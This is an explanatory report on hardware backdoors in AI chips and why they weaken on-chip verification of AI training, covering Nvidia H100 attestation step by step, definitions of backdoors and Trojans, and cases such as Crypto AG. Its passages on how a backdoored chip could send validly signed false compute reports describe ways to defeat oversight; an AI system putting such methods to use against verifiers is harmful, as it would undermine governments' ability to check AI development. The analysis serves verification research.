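# Hardware backdoors and trust in on-chip verification of AI

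## How on-chip verification works and how an AI chip is made

AI chips are processors specialised in the matrix arithmetic used to train and run AI models. The leading AI companies install tens or hundreds of thousands of them, so governments that want to regulate AI have taken an interest in the chips. A hardware-enabled mechanism (HEM) is a function built into an AI chip, or into the equipment around it, that reports on how the owner uses the chip or limits that use. On-chip verification means checking compliance with a rule through functions inside the chip. It is only as reliable as the chip's reports, and a chip may contain a backdoor, which is a hidden function deliberately added to subvert the chip's stated behaviour.

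*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) makes the case for using hardware on the grounds that chips cannot be copied the way data and algorithms can, and that very few companies make the advanced ones. High-end data-centre AI chips were also less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023, so rules aimed at them would affect little else. The paper's definition of a hardware-enabled mechanism (HEM) includes network cards and switches. A HEM does not always require new silicon, because a change to the firmware, the low-level software that starts and manages a chip, may sometimes be enough.

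An essay from the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, compares today's AI market to the used-car market before odometers, when buyers had only the seller's word for how far a car had been driven. The comparison also extends to tampering, which the essay does not mention, since sellers later learned to wind odometers back.

### Who checks whom

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) borrows the terms "prover" and "verifier" from computer security. The prover, which can be a company or a state, is the party whose use of AI chips is in question. The verifier, which can be a government body or an outside organisation, checks the prover's claims. In the paper's scheme, the prover declares which large clusters of chips it owns and what it did with them, and the verifier then tests whether the declaration is accurate and complete.

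The simplest of the three settings considered here is a domestic regulator checking companies on its own territory. The EU's AI Act, for example, puts extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that such rules rely on figures the companies report themselves, and that none of the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom has set up an independent technical way to check them.

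In the second setting, a state that exports AI chips wants to know what happens to them. American export controls assume that someone can check who uses a chip after the sale and can notice when it is shipped onward through a third country. Ansari notes that the controls themselves provide no way to do either.

In the third setting, rival states, such as the United States and China, check each other under an agreement. Each state is both prover and verifier, and each could draw on a government's money and engineers to cheat.

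How hard the prover will try to cheat differs between the three cases. O'Gara and colleagues use a scale that runs from attackers who spend little and fear being discovered, through those who spend heavily but still want to stay hidden, to those who spend heavily and do not care about being discovered. A domestic company with a reputation to lose is probably near the low end of this scale. A state that wants to publicly maintain an agreement it has joined belongs in the middle. A smuggler who already holds contraband chips has little to lose from discovery, but may have a smaller budget than a state.

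### The proposed mechanisms

O'Gara and colleagues describe four HEMs. Location verification would time a chip's signed replies to servers at known places, since a fast reply limits how far away the chip can be. Workload reports would be signed statements of how much computing a chip had done and, more ambitiously, what kind of model or data it involved. Verified cluster configuration would establish how many chips are joined by high-speed links, and could cap that number. Without it, an owner could hide the true size of a training run by submitting accurate reports from only half the cluster. Offline licensing would let a chip run at full capacity only while it held a licence signed by a regulator. Each licence would cover a fixed amount of work, after which the owner would need another.

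Parts of this exist already. Intel sells licences that unlock functions on some of its processors. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip from the Hopper generation, has counters for arithmetic operations and memory traffic, but engineers use them to tune software, and a user can reset such counters. O'Gara and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the H100 encrypted its link to the host computer, and that the direct links between chips would probably need encryption hardware too. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes systems from Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, in which the links between chips also carry encrypted traffic.

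Tamper-resistant metering is further off. Ansari says it still needs research, and cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take another four years for enough chips in use to have it. Silicon area is not the obstacle. One design he reviews uses security blocks of fewer than 40,000 transistors each, so even 10,000 blocks would add up to less than 1% of the 80 billion transistors in an H100.

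### One check, step by step

All four proposals require the verifier to know that a message came from one particular chip and that the chip was running the software it was supposed to run. An attestation is a chip's signed statement about its identity and software. Nvidia has offered attestation since the H100 as part of confidential computing, which hides a cloud customer's data from the company that runs the machines. According to Baker and colleagues, Huawei, Google and the British firm Graphcore have built or announced their own versions.

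Nvidia has published only an outline of how its version works. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) reconstructed much of the rest for the H100 by reading the open parts of the driver code, intercepting messages between the driver and the chip, and comparing the results with Nvidia's patents. Their account makes it possible to follow a single check from beginning to end and see where the verifier has to take something on trust.

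On-chip verification begins in the factory, where each chip receives a secret number, the Device Identity Key, burned into fuses that nobody can reset. The chip signs data with this key, and anyone can check the signature with a matching public key. The small part of the chip that holds its secret keys and checks its first software is called the root of trust, and every other check depends on it. The verifier trusts that no copy of the secret key exists elsewhere and that no other circuit can read it. O'Gara and colleagues would prefer chips to generate their own keys, because someone else has access, at least briefly, to a key made outside the chip and copied in.

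When the chip powers up, it starts secure boot, a procedure that lets it run only firmware with an approved signature. Code in read-only memory checks the first piece of firmware and starts it, that piece checks the next, and so on. On an H100, the first piece belongs to a small controller called the Foundation Security Processor. On some boards, a separate chip from the American firm Microchip also checks this piece. The controller then checks the opening code of a second processor, which in turn checks the large program that manages the whole GPU (graphics processing unit, the usual name for this type of chip).

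During secure boot, the verifier has to trust both the circuit, including its read-only code, and the signing authority. The verifier cannot observe the circuit operating, and whoever holds the maker's signing key can make the chip accept any firmware. The key holder is normally the company that sells the hardware. Baker and colleagues think it may be feasible to transfer the signing authority to a verifier by revoking the old key.

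The chip also measures its firmware, which means it computes a hash of it. A hash is a short number computed from a file, and changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different number. The H100's report has 64 records, each with the hash of one component, such as a piece of firmware or a configuration setting. Nothing outside the chip confirms that the circuit hashed the firmware that is running, so the verifier relies on the circuit again.

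Next the chip derives a second key, the Attestation Key, from its fused secret and some of the firmware measurements, and signs the report with it. It is unclear which circuit does this. Nvidia said in a talk that it was the Foundation Security Processor, while its patents describe a different engine called SEC2. Gu and colleagues consider the difference immaterial for security, because a user has to trust both circuits anyway. That is right for a cloud customer who trusts Nvidia, but for a verifier who does not, the uncertainty shows how little outsiders know about the circuit. The same researchers scanned the control registers that the host computer can still read with the protection switched on. They found 1,042 fields with nonzero values and had no public document to explain what they were all for.

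The verifier's software then receives the signed report and must check that the signature comes from a genuine chip. It follows a chain of five certificates, each used to verify the one below it, up to a root certificate that Nvidia signed itself. The software uses its own stored copy of that root, so that a tampered driver cannot substitute a false one, and it checks with an Nvidia server whether any certificate in the chain has been revoked. These checks assume that Nvidia's certificate authority has certified only genuine chips. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) also notes this reliance on the vendor's keys, and adds that Nvidia's attestation does not show where a machine physically is. Location verification would therefore also need timing measurements.

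In the last step, the software downloads a file of reference values from Nvidia, signed by the company, for the firmware and driver versions that the chip has reported, and compares them with the measurements one by one. A single mismatch means that the chip is not in the expected state. Whoever runs the system decides what happens then. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes a cloud service that applies a similar test to the software that an Intel processor loads at startup. If there is a mismatch, a key server withholds the key to the machine's disk, and the disk stays encrypted.

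A match shows that the chip reports running the firmware Nvidia published, but not that the firmware does what Nvidia says it does. A workload report would depend on the firmware working as described. The verifier would trust a count of arithmetic operations because approved firmware had produced it, and would trust the firmware because of the attestation.

Confidential computing was also designed for a different purpose, which is to protect a customer from the operator of the machines. The threat model that Gu and colleagues describe excludes sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the package to probe the wiring inside. In AI verification, the suspected attacker is the chip's owner, who keeps the chip on site for years.

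### From design code to a working board

Every part of that check depends on circuits and keys from a long production chain. The example here is a current Nvidia data-centre chip, because Nvidia leads the market.

Engineers begin designing a chip by writing code in a hardware description language, which specifies what the circuit should do at each tick of its clock. They commonly license ready-made blocks from other firms for standard functions. NVIDIA, headquartered in Santa Clara, California, according to its annual report for fiscal year 2026, does this work in the United States and in engineering offices abroad, including in Israel and India. Software then translates the code into a netlist, a list of the logic gates and the connections between them. Other software positions the gates and routes the wires to produce the layout, a geometric drawing of each layer of the chip. Most of these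 tools come from Synopsys and Cadence, both Californian companies, and the German group Siemens. The layout contains tens of billions of transistors, so no engineer can check by eye that the tools added nothing.

Nvidia owns no chip factory. For these products, it sends the layout to TSMC, a Taiwanese foundry, which is a company that makes chips to other companies' designs. TSMC converts the layout into masks, the plates that carry the pattern of each layer, and makes most of them itself. It then uses lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML to print the patterns one after another onto silicon wafers, which takes months. Nearly all of this happened in Taiwan until October 2025, when Nvidia and TSMC presented the first Blackwell wafer from TSMC's plant in Arizona.

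Next, a packaging plant cuts the wafer into individual chips and mounts them beside stacks of fast memory on a base that wires them together. Most of the memory comes from SK Hynix in South Korea, and the rest from Samsung and the American company Micron. TSMC does most of the packaging, in Taiwan, and at the end of 2025 the wafers made in Arizona still had to go there to be packaged.

Contract manufacturers then solder the package to a circuit board, along with its power supply, a small memory chip for settings and startup firmware and, on some boards, the Microchip device that takes part in secure boot. The best-known of these manufacturers are Foxconn and Wistron, both Taiwanese, which have plants in several countries, including Taiwan and Mexico. Nvidia's direct customers include server makers, system integrators and distributors, so a board may pass through several more companies before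 it reaches a data centre. In the same annual report, Nvidia describes its supply chain as "mainly concentrated in Asia" and says it is expanding in the United States and Latin America.

Chinese AI chips have a different supply chain. Huawei designs the Ascend series, and its main foundry is SMIC, also a Chinese company. In verification between rival states, each side would therefore be checking some chips that the other side's companies had designed or made.

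The last component is firmware, which Nvidia writes and signs in-house and continues to supply after the chip is sold. Gu and colleagues found that the program that manages the GPU usually comes bundled with Nvidia's driver releases, and that the driver loads it onto the chip at startup. Installing a new driver therefore changes what runs on the chip, and the verifier has to fetch new reference values from Nvidia to match.

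## What counts as a hardware backdoor

A function in a chip is a hardware backdoor if someone put it there deliberately, the party relying on the chip does not know about it, and it can subvert what the chip is stated to do. A secret circuit that made an AI chip undercount its arithmetic operations would qualify, because a verifier would use the count to judge the size of a training run.

Computer security has no single accepted definition of a backdoor, but some existing definitions come close to the one used here. Thomas and Francillon, in *Backdoors*, define a backdoor as an intentional construct that compromises the security the user expects and is known to its implementer but not to the end user. Zdziarski (2016), in *Backdoor*, proposes that a mechanism is a backdoor if it subverts the purposes disclosed to the computer's owner, runs without the owner's consent, and is controlled by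 someone unknown to the owner.

Both definitions protect the user or owner of the machine, but in AI verification the owner is the party under suspicion. A state could ask its own chip industry for a circuit that under-reports large training runs. The owner would know about and consent to the circuit, so it would not count as a backdoor under Zdziarski's test, even though the verifier would receive false figures. The second condition therefore refers to the party relying on the chip. This is often the verifier, but the owner may also rely on the chip, for example to keep a model secret. A function can therefore be a backdoor against one of them and not the other.

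Zdziarski's requirement that someone be in control is also too narrow for this purpose. By his test, the worm Code Red II contained a backdoor, because it let a remote attacker control infected machines, but the My Doom worm did not, because it ran on its own. His test would also exclude a circuit that began to miscount on a preset date, even though its count would be just as false as if someone were controlling it.

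The third condition excludes harmless secrets, which probably include most of the unexplained register fields that Gu and colleagues found on the H100. Missing documentation is a reason to look more closely at a feature, but it does not make the feature a backdoor.

### Trigger and payload

Researchers usually divide a backdoor into a trigger, the condition that activates it, and a payload, the action it then performs. The trigger might be a particular value in the incoming data, a sequence of values, or a certain amount of elapsed time. *TrojanLoC* (2025), a paper on finding malicious changes in design code, explains that attackers choose rare conditions so that normal testing does not activate the payload.

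*Explainability Methods for Hardware Trojan Detection* (2026) gives the example of a trigger that responds to one of 2<sup>n</sup> possible inputs. An attacker who knows the right input can activate the trigger in a single attempt. If n is 64, there are about 18 billion billion inputs, and a tester trying a billion of them every second would need more than 580 years to try them all.

Some backdoors have no trigger. *Automatic Hardware Trojan Insertion using Machine Learning* (2022) describes a type whose payload is always on. To stay hidden, it has to leave the chip's normal functions unchanged and act through less visible effects, such as small changes in current or temperature.

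### "Backdoor" and "Trojan"

Writers disagree about how to distinguish a backdoor from a Trojan. In one usage, a backdoor is added by the designer and a Trojan is secretly inserted by an outsider. Tech Design Forum's *Hardware trojan attacks and countermeasures*, a guide for chip engineers, uses the words roughly this way. It reports no publicly disclosed case of a Trojan deployed without the designer's knowledge, and says the known examples were all backdoors that designers had placed themselves.

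Other sources use "Trojan" more broadly. The lecture slides *Hardware Trojans* (2021) apply it to anything malicious that the seller of a design block might insert, and Sahu (2024), in *A Survey of Chip-Based Hardware Backdoors*, treats "Trojan" and "backdoor" as synonyms. This report uses "backdoor" as the general term, regardless of who added the function, because a verifier might find a suspicious circuit long before learning who put it there. A "Trojan" is a backdoor made by a malicious change to the circuitry.

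### Problems that resemble a backdoor

Anyone with access to a chip's design or production could create a hardware backdoor. A software patch cannot remove the backdoor's circuit from the chip, although new firmware might avoid a known trigger. Finding the backdoor requires examining the design or the physical chip.

An accidental flaw can look exactly like a backdoor. *An Investigation of Hardware Security Bug Characteristics in Open-Source Projects* (2024) distinguishes the two by intent, calling mistakes bugs and deliberate flaws Trojans. Any engineer can create a bug, and ordinary testing or outside researchers can find it because nobody has tried to hide it. Patches sometimes help, as with Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in Intel, AMD and Arm processors that came from circuits meant to speed up programs. Sahu notes that the remedies included operating system patches that often slowed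 the machines down. Baker and colleagues say that makers usually cannot fix a hardware flaw after production, though they can fix some flaws in firmware.

Accidental flaws are common. Baker and colleagues cite an Intel report of 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's confidential computing and root-of-trust technologies. Publicly confirmed backdoors in chips are very rare, so a newly found weakness is more likely to be a mistake than a backdoor. Sahu cautions that the lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that backdoors are rare, because a good backdoor is hard to detect and can look like an accidental flaw.

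A firmware implant is malicious code in the chip's low-level software. The maker could create one, or anyone who obtained the signing key or bypassed secure boot. Installing clean firmware removes it, if the supplier of the clean version is honest. Analysts can look for an implant by reading the code, which is easier than reading a circuit, but Sahu points out that chip vendors tightly control their source code and sometimes encrypt the firmware files. Comparing hashes with reference values could expose an outsider's implant but not the maker's own, because the maker also publishes the reference values.

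Hardware and firmware attacks can also be combined. *A survey of Digital Manufacturing Hardware and Software Trojans* (2023) describes hardware Trojans that change software. A circuit that rewrites the firmware is a hardware backdoor, since it would survive a clean installation and could rewrite the firmware again.

Tampering by the chip's owner happens after delivery, for example when the owner opens the package to probe the wiring. A patch may close the weakness that the owner exploited, but it cannot repair an altered chip. Seals, cameras and unannounced inspections could reveal the tampering. Baker and colleagues list untrusted supply chains and untrusted operating environments as separate problems, and the remedies have little in common. A camera in a data centre, for example, does not protect against a circuit that was already in the chip when it arrived. An owner also has to tamper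 with chips one at a time, while a backdoor in the design is present in every chip of that model.

A side channel is an unintended leak of information through a physical effect, such as a chip's power draw, heat, timing or radio emissions. Every working circuit has such effects, so nobody has to create a side channel, and anyone who can measure the effects can try to exploit them. Software can weaken a side channel, for instance by making an operation take the same time whatever the secret value is, but it cannot remove the physical effect. Finding a side channel requires laboratory measurements. A backdoor may send secrets out through a side channel, in which case the backdoor is the circuit that produces the signal.

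A disclosed control function lets the maker or a regulator observe or restrict a chip with the knowledge of everyone concerned. Offline licensing would be an example. The designer builds the function into the chip, and an update can remove it only if the designer allowed for that. It can be found by reading the documentation, but only a technical examination can show that it does nothing undocumented.

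Sahu is willing to call some functions of this kind backdoors, including Intel's Management Engine, a separate processor with extensive access to the rest of the computer, and the "kill switch" that lets John Deere disable stolen tractors. By Zdziarski's test, a fully disclosed function is not a backdoor, although he thinks a disclosed tool for government surveillance would be worse than one. The definition used here requires secrecy, so it also excludes disclosed functions. A known kill switch can do as much damage as a secret one, but the parties to an agreement can at least argue about it before they sign. The dispute over location tracking in Nvidia's chips also raises the question of whether a disclosed function can be a backdoor.

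The disclosure also has to reach the device's user. The Clipper chip, an encryption chip developed by the US National Security Agency, gave the government a way to decrypt messages. The press had reported this, but the manual for the AT&T telephone device that contained the chip did not mention it, so Zdziarski counts the device as backdoored.

### Where a backdoor enters

Each stage of production gives different people the opportunity to add a backdoor. The stage also determines which records contain the change.

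| Stage | Who could add it | Where it first appears |
|---|---|---|
| Design code | An engineer at the chip company, or the company itself | The design code |
| Purchased design block | The firm that sells the block | The block's code, or its netlist if the seller supplies no code |
| Design software | The toolmaker, or an intruder who has altered the tools | The netlist or the layout |
| Layout | The engineers who prepare it, or the foundry once it has the file | The altered copy of the layout |
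| Mask | The foundry or an outside mask maker | The mask |
| Foundry process | The foundry | The silicon |
| Packaging | The packaging plant | The finished package |
| Board | The board manufacturer, or someone who intercepts the shipment | The board |

An inspector checks a chip by comparing it with a record, but the comparison can't reveal a backdoor that the record already contains. If a backdoor is in the design code, design software carries it into the netlist and the layout, so the finished chip matches its layout. A change made at the foundry appears in none of the design files, so only an examination of the silicon could reveal it.

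Sahu considers backdoors easier to add during design than during fabrication, where the attacker needs physical access and a deep understanding of the layout. This comparison assumes an infiltrator who has to get past the company's own controls. A foundry working for its government would already have both the access and the understanding. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) likewise argues that hardware backdoors, which most security work can ignore, are highly relevant to AI agreements because the actors involved are so capable. It names Nvidia, TSMC, Micron and Intel among the many companies whose honesty both sides would need to be confident in.

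*Ten years of hardware Trojans* adds testing and distribution to the attacker's opportunities. A dishonest tester need only pass altered chips as good ones. Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues (2013) mention that an attacker could replace a chip with a modified copy during assembly or shipping.

A malicious component on the board is outside the AI chip, but Sahu includes such components because they can give an attacker similar low-level access. They also matter for verification, since secure boot can depend on parts of the board. In the best-known hardware backdoor allegation, Bloomberg reported in 2018 that Chinese spies had planted tiny chips on server boards from the American company Super Micro. The companies involved strongly denied it, and Sahu notes that no definitive evidence has emerged.

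### Effects on verification

*TrojanLoC* sorts Trojans by whether they change a chip's function, leak information, deny service or degrade performance. In verification, Trojans could produce false reports, leak secrets, forge signatures or disable chips. Researchers have built working examples of several kinds of hardware backdoor, though none of the effects below requires a particular design.

A genuine chip with a backdoor can send a false report with a valid signature. The backdoor's payload might lower the reported count of arithmetic operations, or report the hash of the approved firmware while the chip runs something else. The verifier's software would accept the report because it was signed with the right key.

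Anyone who obtains the chip's secret key can use an ordinary computer to sign any statement in the chip's name, including statements about work the chip never did. A backdoor could leak the key, but a factory that had kept a copy could forge signatures without altering the chip. The copied key is not a hardware backdoor because the chip contains no hidden function, and examining the chip would not reveal the copy.

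The other secrets on a chip, such as model weights and training data, belong to its owner. A backdoor that leaks them would harm the prover, which may therefore refuse to use foreign chips or to run a verifier's software on its own chips. A backdoor that disables chips, or makes them slow or unreliable, would also harm the prover. A rival state could use one to shut down a country's data centres in a crisis. This risk has little to do with checking compliance, but it would affect whether the country accepted the chips.

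### Hard cases

Everyone who relies on attestation knows that the chip's maker can sign new firmware, so this power is a disclosed control function, even though the maker could use it to install a version that gives false counts. That version would be a firmware implant. Zdziarski discusses a similar case, in which a secret court order forces a company to send out spyware through its update system. He considers the update system a backdoor in that case, because the company has not disclosed the system's new purpose or the government's control over it. The two classifications differ mainly in whether they label the firmware or the update system, since the circuit that checks signatures is unchanged in both cases. Even if that circuit works as disclosed, a verifier would still have to worry about who holds the signing key.

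An undocumented debugging port is more likely to qualify. Chipmakers build in test circuits to find faults in new chips. Such a port meets all three conditions if it still works after the sale, gives access to the secret key or the counters, and appears in no document that the verifier has seen. "Deliberate" here means that somebody knowingly built the function, whatever they planned to do with it. A port can therefore qualify even if it is a leftover debugging function, which Thomas and Francillon observe is how many manufacturers explain backdoors.

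A stricter test of motive is hard to apply, as Zdziarski found with a service on Apple's iPhones that bypassed the encryption of backups. Apple said the service was for diagnostics. Zdziarski could show that it ran without users' consent and that makers of forensic tools had exploited it for law enforcement, but he left open whether Apple had meant to defeat the encryption. An AI chip's debugging port becomes a disclosed function if the maker documents it, and it can no longer subvert anything if the maker permanently disables it before sale, although the verifier would want proof that it had been disabled.

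A random-number generator with less randomness than stated is a backdoor if someone weakened it on purpose. Suppose a chip makes a secret key from what should be 128 unpredictable bits, but only 40 of them are unpredictable to someone who knows the weakness. That person could try all of the roughly 1.1 trillion possible keys in about 18 minutes at a billion guesses per second. With all 128 bits, the same search would take about 10<sup>22</sup> years. Statistical tests might not detect the weakness, because they check whether the numbers look evenly spread and cannot rule out that someone can predict them.

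The weak generator does not fit some published definitions. Thomas and Francillon hold that every backdoor has a trigger, and the generator has none. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Hardware Trojans Design* (2016) defines a Trojan as extra circuitry, which a weakened generator may not contain. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) has a definition that fits because it covers any malicious design change that makes it possible to bypass or disable a system's security.

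Whether a deliberately unfixed bug counts as a backdoor depends on when the maker found it. If a company discovers before production that a certain command resets a supposedly permanent counter, then ships the chips anyway and tells nobody, it has knowingly put a bypass into each of them. That counts as a backdoor, though the label is harsh if the company was only trying to meet a deadline. If the company finds the bug after the chips have shipped and keeps quiet, it has concealed an accidental flaw, because nobody put the bug there deliberately.

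Zdziarski accepts that a maker could leave a mechanism vulnerable on purpose, but says that this is difficult to demonstrate. Thomas and Francillon use the term "deniable backdoor" for a weakness that looks like a bug but was arguably intended, and they conclude that it cannot be distinguished from an accident on technical grounds alone. With software, investigators can sometimes search the version history to see who added a line and when, as they did after a failed attempt to put a backdoor into the Linux operating system in 2003. The equivalent history for a chip is in the maker's internal design records, which a verifier would normally have no right to see.

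## Why a possible backdoor undermines on-chip verification

The argument against on-chip verification does not depend on anyone finding a backdoor. It has four premises:

1. A chip's report is only as reliable as the chip.
2. Some party has the access and the motive to subvert the chip.
3. The other side cannot rule out this subversion at an acceptable cost.
4. That doubt is enough reason to withhold reliance on the report.

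If all four premises hold, a verifier should not rely on on-chip reports even if no chip has a backdoor. The chipmaker cannot answer this argument by fixing a flaw, because the objection is that outsiders cannot tell whether one exists. The premise about cost depends on how well outsiders can inspect chips, check designs, divide production among suppliers, or move verification to separate equipment. Each of these methods must be examined separately, and the other premises can be tested first.

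### Can a report be more reliable than the chip?

Cryptography does not remove the need for a trustworthy chip, because a chip can put a valid signature on a false count. Baker and colleagues describe a similar problem with firmware, which attests to itself during secure boot, so malicious firmware might hide its malicious properties. They compare this to a trick that the computer scientist Ken Thompson described in 1984, in which a compiler, the program that translates source code into machine code, adds a backdoor that does not appear in the source code of the programs it translates.

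A better objection is that the verifier has other evidence. Inspectors can count chips, and a verifier can re-run a sample of the declared work on its own machines. Scher and Thiergart argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that such access can often substitute for technical mechanisms that are not yet ready. Even untrusted chip reports may help inspectors, because they commit the prover to detailed figures and so give inspectors more to check. But the confidence still comes from the inspection, and figures that nobody can check are only as trustworthy as the chip that produced them.

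Comparing chips' reports could expose tampering with a few boards but could miss a backdoor in the chip design. Thousands of chips work together on a large training run, so if one under-reported, its figures would not match the others'. A backdoor in the design could make all the chips under-report by the same proportion, so their figures would still match.

However, a chip with a backdoor can still send the verifier true reports, provided that the prover doesn't control the backdoor. If American intelligence had a secret way into an American chip in Shanghai, for example, the chip's operation counts could still be accurate. The verifier only needs the chip to resist tampering by whoever would gain from a false report.

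### The verifier's fear and the prover's fear

Discussions of backdoors often conflate two fears. A verifier that fears the chips will send false reports on the prover's behalf will ignore the reports. A prover will refuse to install the chips or sign the agreement if it fears that they will leak its secrets to the verifier or obey the verifier's commands, such as an order to shut down.

When the United States is the verifier and American-designed chips are in a Chinese data centre, the prover has more reason to fear a backdoor than the verifier, because the American government has much easier access to Nvidia than the Chinese government does. Chinese authorities have already questioned Nvidia about possible backdoors. Apart from tampering after delivery, the American verifier has less to worry about, because to falsify the reports through a backdoor, China would have had to compromise the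 design through an employee or a purchased design block, or compromise the chip at a supplier further down the chain.

With Chinese-designed chips in China, the verifier has reason to distrust the chip, because the Chinese government could ask its own industry to make chips that produce false reports. The Chinese owner has little reason to fear the chip itself, although it may fear whatever the verifier wants to add, such as new firmware. China would have the same worry about false reports from American-designed chips in American data centres. Those are nearly all the chips it would need to check in the United States, whereas the chips in China are a mixture of foreign and domestic designs.

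A neutral data centre that re-ran both states' declared work would solve only part of the problem, because someone would still have to supply its chips. If the chips were American, China would worry both that they leaked the models it submitted as a prover and that they produced false results when it checked American work as a verifier. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, write that it is extremely difficult to find or create a third-party inspector that all major powers would trust. A chip supplier that they would all trust seems no easier to find.

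A measure that reassures one side can worry the other. If the verifier holds the firmware signing key, the prover can no longer install firmware that gives false counts, but the verifier could install firmware that copies the prover's models. For offline licensing, Baker and colleagues suggest a compromise in which a known set of the prover's own chips approves licences and the verifier monitors all communication with those chips. The verifier would then know about every licence but could not remotely shut down the prover's chips by withholding one, though a hidden circuit could still shut them down.

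### Access and motive

Most security work assumes that at least one of the companies involved is honest. Baker and colleagues observe that this assumption may fail in AI verification, because a government could coordinate the chip's designer, manufacturer, cloud provider and user against the verifier. Many of the computer security experts they interviewed said that the threats in AI verification differ from those they normally consider.

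Scher and Thiergart take hardware backdoors seriously because the adversaries are leading states. They consider adversaries in the top class of a published scale of attackers, who have physical access to the chips and might spend billions of dollars on defeating the verification. A backdoor far too expensive for a criminal could take up only a small part of that budget.

A domestic regulator has less reason to suspect a backdoor. An AI company that buys its chips from Nvidia has no access to their design, and Nvidia would need a strong reason to risk its business by helping one customer cheat. Google is an exception because it designs AI chips for its own use, so a regulator that relied on those chips' reports would be trusting hardware designed by the company it was checking.

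Timing also limits who could have a useful backdoor. A design takes years to reach data centres in large numbers, so anyone who placed a backdoor in today's chips did so before any agreement existed and had to guess which functions a verifier would use. A backdoor that altered one counter might be useless, but one that gave access to the chip's memory or secret key would probably be useful under any agreement.

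### The historical record

States have subverted equipment before. The best-documented confirmed case is Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of encryption machines. American intelligence agencies cooperated with the company's Swedish owner from the 1950s, and in 1970 the CIA and the West German intelligence service secretly took the company over. It sold machines with weakened encryption so that the agencies could read the buyers' messages. According to Swissinfo, more than 100 countries bought its devices, believing it was a neutral Swiss firm. Kornbluh (2020) writes that the spying lasted more than half a century.

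Schneier's *Crypto AG Was Owned by the CIA* (2020) notes that people in the field had long known about the weakened machines, and that the news was a classified CIA history that journalists had obtained. The Swiss parliament's intelligence oversight committee, the GPDel, then investigated. Its report, *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), confirms that Switzerland's foreign intelligence service had reliable information from autumn 1993 that foreign agencies owned the firm and that the firm exported weak devices. The committee also judged the CIA history authentic, according to *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* (2020), an English translation of the summary with further extracts.

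The case suggests that a conspiracy of this kind may not soon come to light. Within the Swiss service, only its successive heads and at most two other employees knew. Federal police investigated the company in 1994 and 1995 but had to stop before they could establish who owned it. The firm also seems to have supplied different customers with different machines. The committee assumes that Swiss authorities never received weak ones, and an important reason it gives is that they could inspect the devices and even influence their design. If a chipmaker did the same, finding a sound chip in one shipment would be little evidence that the next shipment was sound.

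Interception of network equipment in transit is also confirmed, although the evidence is a leaked document. The NSA's *Stealthy Techniques Can Crack Some of SIGINT's Hardest Targets* (2010), an article in the agency's internal newsletter, describes how staff diverted shipments of servers and routers to a secret location, installed "beacon implants", repacked the equipment and sent it on. One altered device was bound for the Syrian Telecommunications Establishment, for use in Syria's internet backbone. Several months later, the device made contact with the NSA. The agency then found that a mobile phone network used the same backbone, and began collecting the network's call records.

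In its *Customer Recommendations*, the American network equipment company Cisco treats the account as an allegation and notes that the document contains no information about specific Cisco products, implant techniques or new vulnerabilities. Schneier (2015), in *Cisco Shipping Equipment to Fake Addresses to Foil NSA Interception*, reports that photographs showed NSA employees opening a Cisco box, and that Cisco's chief executive complained personally to President Obama.

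In 2012, Sergei Skorobogatov of the University of Cambridge and Christopher Woods announced that they had found a backdoor in the ProASIC3, a military-grade chip whose circuit the customer configures after buying it. They had extracted an undocumented key that they said gave access to configuration data the customer believed was protected. Microsemi, the American company that sold the chip, denied having designed any feature that would let someone bypass the user's security, and the claim remains contested. The access may have been left over from factory testing, but that alone would not rule out a backdoor under the definition used here.

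The claims in Bloomberg's 2018 story about Super Micro server boards were denied. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Chip Backdoors*, most reports of hardware backdoors have ended similarly, with one side alleging a backdoor and the other denying it. Without an altered board that independent experts can examine, the story adds almost nothing to the evidence.

Both confirmed cases therefore involved sabotage of finished equipment, and neither is a public example of a malicious circuit hidden in a chip. John Hallman of Siemens EDA, which makes chip design software, told Semiconductor Engineering that there are no openly documented cases of anyone maliciously implanting an exploitable hardware backdoor. He called this "the party line" and added that people in hardware are much more tight-lipped than people in software. He also said academic research has shown that such a backdoor is very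 possible.

Sahu also mentions this reluctance to disclose. Like the difficulty of detection, it would make backdoors look rarer than they are. Another reason he gives is that the risk to the attacker is too great for the likely payoff, which would make backdoors actually rare.

States have probably had little need for malicious circuits while there were so many ways in through software. A serious AI agreement could change that, because a backdoor could let a state conduct a secret training run that its rivals believed was impossible. A verification system with carefully checked firmware would also close some of the easier software routes, making the hardware a more attractive target. Matthew Hicks, a hardware security researcher at Virginia Tech, told Semiconductor Engineering that an attacker who wants to beat a security system targets the fundamentals it is based on.

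The record is also limited because all four cases concern access to a user's equipment or data. None involves a device that sent false reports to an inspector, so they support the prover's fear much more than the verifier's. The closest well-known precedent for the verifier's fear is the Volkswagen case, in which the company admitted in 2015 that software in its diesel cars recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution while the test was running. The case involved software rather than a circuit, and no state was behind it. But the company under inspection had built the device that deceived the inspectors, and a state relying on its own chip industry would be in the same position.

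When a state checks chips designed by a rival, it is sound to assume that the rival had the access and motive to insert a backdoor, even without a confirmed case in a manufactured chip. This assumption is doubtful for a prover that merely bought its chips from a company abroad.

### Ruling a backdoor out

The Swiss case is also relevant to whether the other side can feasibly rule out subversion. The GPDel found that Swiss institutions had been able to find and repair weaknesses in several types of encryption device. As *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* relates, the GPDel thought the close access this required was possible only with suppliers who develop and manufacture in Switzerland, and it considered buying encryption equipment from foreign suppliers irresponsible. But even domestic production did not guarantee security. Some time between 2002 and 2008, it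 emerged that another Swiss manufacturer had sold insecure equipment to the federal government and two large corporations.

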